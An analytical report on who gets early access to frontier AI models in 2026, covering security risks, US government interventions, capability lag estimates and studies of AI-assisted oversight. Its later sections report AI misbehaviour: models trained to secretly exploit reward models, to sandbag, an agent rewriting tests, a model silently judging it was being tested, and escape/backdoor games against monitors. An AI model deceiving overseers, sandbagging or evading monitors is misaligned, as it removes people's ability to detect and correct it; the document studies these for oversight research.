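Kokotajlo and Patel fear what a lab might do with a model that nobody else has. People who fear that thieves, hostile states or careless users might misuse such a model would give the strongest models first to a small, vetted group that a government helps choose. Between June and October 2026, the US government tried several versions of this approach, and each affected which overseers could get a model and when.

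### Every user is a way in

Anyone who can use an unreleased model could have their account hacked or reveal what they know about the model. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 users and about 63% with 1,000.

Overseers add to this risk because they need more access than customers do. A hacker who takes over a tester's account before the lab has finished its defences may get a helpful-only model, perhaps with access to its internals, rather than the customer version that refuses to help with attacks.

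The same calculation also shows the argument's limits. If 1,000 employees already use the model, admitting 50 equally careful evaluators raises the chance of a leak from about 63% to 65%. If each evaluator is ten times as risky as an employee, the chance rises to about 78%. So the evaluators' security matters more than their number. Keeping outsiders away also does little to prevent leaks if the lab gives the model to its whole staff.

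### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier labs. Google supported the project.

They describe seven risks. An attacker might steal the model by copying its weights or training an imitation on its answers. An attacker might also tamper with the model, get around its safeguards, or learn enough about the lab's methods to build something similar. To get in, an attacker might steal an evaluator's login or use an account the lab forgot to close when a project ended. Someone might also expose sensitive material by accident. Any of these could help someone use the model to do real harm.

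Some of this has happened. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the whole model, including its weights, leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Stolen logins are also a familiar problem, as METR's security incidents showed. But Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the attacks they list are hypothetical.

They rate how much each kind of access would help an attacker. This is part of their assessment:

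| What the evaluator can do | Steal the model | Tamper with it | Get round safeguards | Expose material by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See its training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

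The ratings are expert judgements, and the authors expect them to change. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, but this includes fine-tuning, which testers often want to do. Test results are sensitive too, since an attacker could use a report on a model's weaknesses to decide where to start.

This is the best evidence for the security case, but Hurel and colleagues would match the protections to each kind of access rather than impose a blanket restriction. They warn that developers' caution already leaves evaluators without information they need. Their paper doesn't cover government testers, so it can't show that an agency would guard a model better than a well-run nonprofit.

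### Why a government might go first

Suppose a new model finds a security flaw in software that hundreds of water companies use. An evaluator such as METR could tell the lab and the software's maker. A government could also check secret intelligence for signs that a hostile group already knows about the flaw, order its own agencies to fix their systems and warn the water companies privately. An evaluator has no such powers. Voters also don't choose an evaluator's staff, but they can at least remove a government that handles the danger badly.

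These are good reasons for a government to have a model early, but weaker reasons for it to have the model before other testers, because officials can act on a finding no matter who makes it. Giving the government access first helps most if a flaw is likely to leak before officials can fix it, or if other testers might misuse what they find.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

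1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with a classified set of benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

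Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes the arrangement as a significant new structure because of its classified tests and review period.

The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own defences and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes. Officials would therefore have some way to act on what they learned from early access.

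Government testers could get up to 30 days with a model. How much outside evaluators could lose depends on whether they count as trusted partners. Under the order, the partners' early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suits a bank or a power company better than a group studying deception. The lab that finished checkpoint C on 20 March released it on 20 April. If the government had the full 30 days, other partners would get C on 19 April, a day before the public. The lab would have to delay the release or leave its outside evaluators hardly any time.

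The order gives the government access before other outsiders, but the lab's own staff don't have to wait, and its researchers could already be using the model to build its successor. The threshold also measures only hacking ability. A model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, even though it might be the one alignment testers most want to see.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

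A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled the models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

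The administration said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right without the government's evidence.

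The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards, and Anthropic had said publicly that narrower methods probably existed. If officials considered even a narrow method unacceptable, they should have settled that during the tests. Early access for government testers is much less useful if the officials who decide don't agree beforehand on what result would stop a release.

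The models came back in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). The group had more than 100 members, all American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had eased the controls on Fable as well.

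To reach the settlement, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company maintained that the technique had only helped with routine defensive work. If so, the settlement took a harmless use away from people who secure software. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models for weaknesses before release.

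Outside safety researchers lost access to the strongest public model for about two and a half weeks. Read literally, the directive also cut off British government testers and foreign nationals on Anthropic's safety and security teams. Although it was meant to reduce danger, it did not stop Anthropic's American researchers from using the models to build new ones.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. Both could be true, since officials can influence who gets a model early without formal power to approve its release.

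### The request about British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Labs voluntarily let it test models before release, so it depends on their goodwill.

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The purpose was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

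Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, cites reports that the institute would not get these models for testing either.

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Developers are still not required to share their models.

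British testers lost their chance to examine at least one important model before its release. They could test public models afterwards, like anyone else, but too late to influence the launch.

### Nationality and competence

METR, an American group, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British institute had none, even though, as Stan notes, Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The obvious difference between the two is nationality, and it is hard to explain the unequal access by skill or security, especially given METR's security incidents.

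A government may reasonably worry about foreign users, since another state might pressure its citizens abroad and officials need some simple way to decide whom to trust. But nationality is a crude test that would admit a careless American and exclude the foreign engineer who built a model's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that companies would now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. Those checks would take time and money without showing a lab whether someone is competent.

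Making allies wait also hurts the United States. British and American organisations use much of the same software, so a flaw that a British tester finds may be one that American agencies need to fix. If both governments started on the same day, they could compare results while the lab still had time to respond. The American government might want a few days alone with a particularly dangerous model, but that is a much narrower policy than going first on every new model.

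RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also warns that sudden restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese ones with downloadable weights. American testers would then have less chance to examine the models those countries use.

### What a government wants the model for

An agency with early access can study a model or use it. The stated reason for the September request was to secure American systems. A model that is good at finding flaws would be very useful for that, and just as useful for breaking into other people's systems. The NSA, which decides whether a model meets the threshold, both protects government networks and spies on foreign ones. In 30 days, it could find a flaw and get it fixed, or keep it secret and exploit it.

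The June order partly addresses this by allowing restrictions on how the government uses a model, so a lab could ask for an agreement that permits only testing and defence. But the lab might not be able to insist on one. Bove recounts that earlier in the year, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little power to refuse "voluntary" access. A company on good terms with the government may not want to refuse, since trusted status can help it win contracts.

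Secrecy also weakens the claim that a government answers to voters. The public can't tell whether the NSA's threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it fairly to companies they dislike. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, which has published legal powers to demand information, evaluate models and bring in independent experts. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers. But a government could publish how long it may keep a model to itself, what it may use the model for and how a company can appeal.

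Anthropic's June statement said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear and fair legal process based on technical facts. A law like that would preserve most of the benefits of letting a government go first and make it harder to use access to punish a company.

### What technical controls can fix

Theft, stolen logins and forgotten accounts are the easiest risks to reduce. A lab can keep the model on its own computers and have evaluators work in an environment that nothing can leave. Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys, logs of each session and credentials that expire automatically. A lab can make it harder to copy a model through its answers by limiting each evaluator's access and looking for suspicious patterns in their questions. Embedding evaluators makes much of this simpler. None of these measures depends on the user's nationality,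 and most work as well for 50 organisations as for five, though the cost rises with each one.

People's memories are harder to control. An evaluator who learns how a lab trains its models can't unlearn it, and a method for getting round a safeguard may fit on a sheet of paper, so labs have to rely on vetting and contracts. Hurel and colleagues suggest a deadline for reporting any dangerous ability to the developer, with legal protection for good-faith researchers.

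Employees can also reveal too much to an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation doesn't establish that they did it, or that any disclosure would have put the public at risk. But locking down computers can't stop staff from talking, and fear of dismissal can easily deter them from conversations that an evaluator needs. METR's study of Anthropic relied heavily on staff interviews. A lab could protect its secrets and preserve these conversations if it agreed in advance which subjects its staff may discuss with an evaluator, and gave them a safe way to raise anything else.

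RUSI's framework focuses more on people who steal or mishandle a model than on a model that misbehaves by itself. An evaluator who runs a helpful-only model as an agent needs containment at least as good as the lab's. OpenAI's containment failed in July, so a small organisation shouldn't expect to do better with a few locked-down laptops. It seems safer to run the most dangerous tests at the lab, or at a government facility built for them, than to send the model to each evaluator.

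## How much overseers lose when their tools lag behind

An outside evaluator might get a new model three months after a lab's own engineers, or six, or never. The cost depends on how fast models improve. If some measure of their ability doubles every *d* months, someone whose model is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months for tasks that are mostly software work. At that rate, the time horizon of frontier tools would be about 1.8 times (2^(3/3.6)) that of tools three months behind.

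| Lag | Factor by which the older model trails |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 |
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 5.7 |

The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A private model three months ahead would reach about 48 hours, and one six months ahead about 86. These estimates wouldn't change much if the doubling time were slightly different. If it were four months, a three-month lead would multiply the time horizon by 1.7 and a six-month lead by 2.8.

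### Task length and useful work

An overseer whose model has a 27-hour time horizon doesn't get three times as much done as one whose model has a 9-hour horizon. The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and how much failure matters depends on the job. Someone hunting for security flaws can run the model 20 times and keep any attack that works, because they can test each one. But a monitor that misses half of all sabotage attempts is a poor one. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success, which would require many more tasks, all very short and hard to design.

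The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that real work tends to involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's *Notes* describes a related test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests.

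Much of oversight is messy in this way. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

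A new model may be much better than the old one at programming but only slightly better at deciding what to test. So an engineer who builds monitoring software probably loses more from a six-month lag than a colleague who decides what the software should look for.

### When growth itself speeds up

If AI ability keeps doubling at its current rate, a three-month lag will keep overseers behind by a factor of 1.8. If the doubling time shrinks, the same lag will put them further behind. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, the factor would be 3.2, the same as for a six-month lag now. With a doubling time of 0.9 months, it would be about 10.

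Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* puts this more generally. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best model at time T, meaning how much faster people work with it. Someone who is *L* months behind trails by a factor of U(T)/U(T−L), which is the growth in uplift over the last *L* months. If the monthly percentage growth in uplift keeps increasing, that ratio keeps rising even when the lag stays the same.

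In June, Nardo illustrated this with figures for software research from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Date | Uplift with the best internal model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 (AI can do all of a lab's coding) | 2? | 1.5? |
| February 2029 | 84 (AI beats top experts at nearly all mental work) | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 (superintelligence) | 84 | 9 |

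The question marks are Nardo's. With a three-month lag, outsiders would be behind by a factor of 1.4 in June 2028, about 9 in February 2029 and 20 in May 2029. With a six-month lag, they would end up behind by a factor of about 190.

Nardo warns that the table probably overstates the gap, since much of outsiders' work would be sped up less by AI than software research is. An uplift of 1,700 is also so far outside anyone's experience that we can conclude little from the last row except that the uplift would be very large. It is easier to believe that the gap will widen, because that only requires growth to accelerate. The table's dates may already be too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's later findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an earlier and faster scenario from the same forecasters.

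### How far Anthropic's public models trailed

METR's study of Anthropic can be used to compare the models staff were using with the models customers could buy. Its chart scores both on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method puts models and tests on one difficulty scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

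Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. Anthropic's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one, or 5.4 including the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market.

Converting points into months requires dividing by the number of points Anthropic's models gain each month. Five points would be two and a half months of progress at two points a month, or five months at one point a month. That monthly rate is missing, and the growth rate of Epoch's public index can't replace it, because so little data connects the two versions of the index that their scores aren't comparable.

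Access dates give a rougher estimate. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. By the formula, that gap of about three and a half months is a factor of 1.9. Fable 5 may have been better than the version staff had in February, but Anthropic's staff had also made progress by June.

Both measures compare Anthropic only with itself. An outside researcher can also buy models from OpenAI and Google, so the real gap is smaller whenever either company sells a better model than Claude.

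### Anthropic's faster progress

A gap of a few months also covers more progress than it used to. Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. In the main benchmark analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

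If that is right, a three-month lag now covers as many index points as a 5.7-month lag did before (confidence interval 4.5 to 8.4 months). This is another measure of the same gap, so multiplying it by the factors in the first table would count some of the progress twice.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models to include. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper.

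With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to someone who oversees the whole industry.

Outsiders were also slow to find out about the acceleration. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. It reached 1.9 only with the newest internal models. An overseer whose tools lag by several months therefore learns late how fast the lag is growing.

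### What staff say about their own speed

None of this shows how much more work people do with a better model, but Anthropic has asked its staff, and their estimates have risen quickly. An earlier system card, quoted in a thread that the forum user wunan shared, reported a median of 2 times and a mean above 3 for heavy users. The card for Mythos Preview reported 4 times. In October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

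These numbers compare working with AI to working without it. Overseers with an older model still have AI, so their loss is measured by the ratio between the two models' uplifts. If the figures of 4 and 12 were both accurate, someone who still had Mythos Preview in October would have gotten a third of the best available uplift. But different people were probably answering different questions, so I wouldn't put much weight on that ratio.

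Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the Mythos Preview card for not explaining what "4 times" meant. The plainest reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 times. An employee might finish this week's tasks four times faster than by hand and still be much less than four times as valuable, because some of those tasks weren't worth doing until AI made them quick.

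Redwood Research also estimated what a real fourfold gain would do:

research progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With four times the labour and the same computing power for experiments, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Roughly a third of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so AI overall would improve about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour.

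METR's later findings make the fourfold figure more plausible, at least for the autumn. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires a labour gain of nearly 4 by Redwood Research's formula. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a labour gain of about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. She reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, the labour gain has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. She goes higher because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

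Measuring code output gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good as before and no wordier, though others at METR disagree.

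### Surveys and trials

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR still accepted the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests.

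METR also doubted that people can judge their own speed. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down while the programmers believed they were working faster. That result has led many people to discount self-reports.

A controlled trial avoids the problem by assigning some tasks to be done with AI and others without it, but good trials have become harder to run. In a February update on its newer study, METR (2026) described how developers chose which tasks to include. One said that going back to working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If developers leave out the tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial misses the work where AI helps most and understates the benefit. METR planned shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules.

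The trials therefore can't show how much the autumn's models help, because the February update came before most Anthropic staff had used even Mythos Preview for a full day. All these figures are also for programmers and AI developers. Overseers who mostly write software might gain about as much, but those who design tests or interpret results probably gain less.

### Computing power

Redwood Research's formula can give a rough idea of how much a lag slows a team that runs experiments. If labour uplift grows as fast as task length, which is a generous assumption, a team with the newest model would have 1.8 times the effective labour of a team three months behind. By the formula, it would do about 40% more research (1.8^0.55 ≈ 1.4). With a six-month lag, the difference would be about 90%.

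Those results depend heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing power. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which gives a gain of 20% to 50% for three months. It chose those exponents for AI development, so they may not suit oversight. Oversight tasks vary in how much computing power they need, from little for reading logs to a lot for training a model to misbehave in order to study it.

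By the same formula, a team three months behind could catch up by doubling its computing power for experiments, and a team six months behind would need about four times as much. Some safety groups may find the extra computing power easier to get than an unreleased model, but it wouldn't put them level with a lab. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers do.

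### Judgement and waiting

A researcher at Anthropic told METR that some experiments there never used to happen because writing the code for one could take a day or two. With AI, staff try far more ideas. Overseers can benefit in the same way, but a team that runs five times as many tests has five times as many results to interpret, and somebody still has to decide which ones matter. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for Anthropic's speedup, which suggests that people remain scarce even at a company with the best models.

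Some checks also can't go faster than the thing they check. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

Consider an evaluation that takes 20 working days with an older model:

| Work | With the older model | With a model 3.2 times as fast at programming |
|---|---|---|
| Write the tests and software | 8 days | 2.5 days |
| Run the tests | 6 days | 6 days |
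| Interpret the results | 4 days | 4 days |
| Discuss them with the lab | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 20 days | 14.5 days |

Even if a model wrote all the software instantly, 12 days of work would remain. AI could save more time by also interpreting the results, but that depends on whether the evaluators can trust its judgement.

Developers face delays like these too, and they don't seem to have slowed Anthropic much. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. The work overseers have to check may therefore keep growing, which is a reason to worry about the access gap even if a better model helps them only modestly.

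### The power to delay a release

Finishing an evaluation sooner helps only if someone can act on the results. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. On that schedule, the evaluators in the example would finish ten days after the release with the old model and four and a half days after it with the new one. They would be better off with the old model and the right to delay the release until they had finished.

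Staff inside a lab may have more influence, as OpenAI's testers did when the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But they too depend on executives who are willing to listen. A better model might help them find a fault earlier or explain it more convincingly, but it wouldn't give them the authority to stop a chief executive who has already decided to launch.

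## Whether a stronger AI makes a better overseer

A better model saves an overseer time, but the case for early access also assumes that it will catch more problems. That seems true for some kinds of checking and doubtful for others. A person can confirm a bug that the model reports, but if it reports finding none, there may be no bug, or the model may have missed one, or found one and not reported it.

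### How AI helps people check

AI-assisted oversight means using AI systems to help people check the work or behaviour of other AI systems. In its simplest form, one model critiques another's work and a person decides whether the criticisms are right. Someone reviewing a program that deletes old backups could easily miss a line that also deletes today's, but once a model points to that line, checking it takes a minute. Developers can train a model for this job by rewarding it when its comments help a weaker judge. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used this method as one of its baselines.

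In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. If they disagree about whether a contract allows early cancellation, one can quote a clause that the other left out, so the judge doesn't have to know the contract as well as they do.

In an automated audit, one AI model tests another for misbehaviour by inventing a situation, playing the other people in it and checking how the tested model responds. The auditing model might pose as a manager who wants a false safety record signed, and keep pressing after the first refusal. Petri, an open-source tool, runs multi-turn conversations of this kind.

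AI can also read records of what a model has done. A monitor reading a coding agent's log might detect that the agent rewrote a test instead of fixing the program. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that many such techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Some tools read a model's internal activity as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It works like this:

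1. One copy of the model turns a set of its internal numbers into a written description.
2. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

The descriptions showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

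### Rating overseers like chess players

Elo ratings come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. If an overseer's rating is *gap* points below that of the system it oversees, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap, the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. If it is 100 points behind, its chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or about 36%. If it is 400 points behind, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

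Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used these ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to study contests between an AI overseer, called the Guard, and an AI model trying to get past it, called the Houdini. They paired Guards and Houdinis of different strengths and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They then compared these role ratings with the models' general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes.

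| Game | The overseer's job | Gain from a stronger overseer | Gain from a stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Large | Smaller |
| Debate | A judge hears two models argue and picks an answer | Clear | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | Small | Large |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Clear | Almost none |

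The Debate result is encouraging because a stronger judge did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This pattern didn't hold for every set of questions, and on one set neither side improved much. In Backdoor Code, stronger saboteurs did better because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. The reviewer was about as likely to notice a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it, so the result is less worrying than it looks.

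Engels and colleagues also calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks one stronger still, and every check has to succeed. With the last system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These figures come from the fitted ratings, not from running actual chains. The basic formula's 9% is for a 400-point gap in skill at the game itself, not in general ability.

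A chain of checks isn't automatically safer than a single check. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the oversight game. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200-point gaps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. A chain can do better than a single check when the overseer starts with an advantage, perhaps because it can read its opponent's logs. If that advantage is worth 400 points in each check, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time.

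### What an upgrade is worth

Real oversight departs from the simple formula partly because general ability doesn't translate evenly into skill at a particular job. A model needs some minimum ability to do the job at all, and past a higher level, extra ability adds nothing. Engels and colleagues showed this with a game in which players take turns counting upward by at most four and try to be the first to reach 21. Once a model knows the winning strategy, a more capable model can't play any better.

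Between those levels, the value of an upgrade depends on how much overseeing skill each extra point of general ability brings. Take an older model that is 400 points behind the system it oversees, both in general ability and in the contest itself. The lab replaces it with a model that has the same general ability as that system:

| Contest points gained per general point | Overseer's position after the upgrade | Chance of success |
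|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360 points behind | 11% |
| 0.5 | 200 points behind | 24% |
| 1 | Level | 50% |
| 1.5 | 200 points ahead | 76% |

In Engels and colleagues' study, stronger code reviewers hardly did better than weaker ones, so code review falls closer to the top of this table. A code reviewer would gain more from a change in the rules, such as requiring a program's author to explain every line, than from greater capability.

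The number of attempts matters too. An overseer that catches only 9% of attempts would still catch at least one of ten about 61% of the time, if each detection were independent. That may be good enough if the model is withdrawn after one detection. But even an overseer with a 50% chance of catching each attempt is almost certain to miss at least one of ten, which is too many if a single success is enough to do the damage.

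The games were also simpler than the work they represent. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people, whereas real attacks can be spread across many files. The debaters had no chance to collude against the judge, and a model's skill at role-playing an escape may differ greatly from its skill at carrying one out. The study is more useful for showing that the benefit of a stronger overseer varies widely than for predicting how often today's overseers succeed.

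### What access did for auditors

Another experiment tested what overseers gain from looking inside a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams knew neither the goal nor how the model had acquired it.

The model's goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The researchers first taught it about supposed quirks in such programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged. They then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks, and it began to exploit others that it had only been taught about.

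Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. Because only one team had such limited access, luck or skill may explain part of the difference. The training data also contained unusually good clues, because the researchers had used it to plant the goal.

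Even so, this is good evidence for giving overseers deep access to the model they're studying. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the teams' AI assistants, so it provides little evidence about giving overseers a better model to work with.

Overseers with deep access to a model can still fail to detect that it is underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to do this, and another tried to distinguish them from models that were simply weak. Conversation alone didn't reliably reveal the difference, and neither did simple methods of reading the models' internals. Further training was better at bringing out hidden ability, but it could also improve an honest model and so raise a false alarm.

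Tools have improved since then. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their translation tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than those without the tool, and could succeed even without the training data that had helped the human teams in 2025. But the tool starts from copies of the model it describes, so building it requires that model's weights. A lab that wants such a tool ready on the first day of staff use has to let its interpretability team start building it before then.

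### AI systems as safety researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI can take over some safety research altogether. In the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles oversight itself. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which made mistakes. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

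(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic estimates that the agents' 800 combined hours cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the example above, the researchers' student would score about 65% and the agents' student about 79%.

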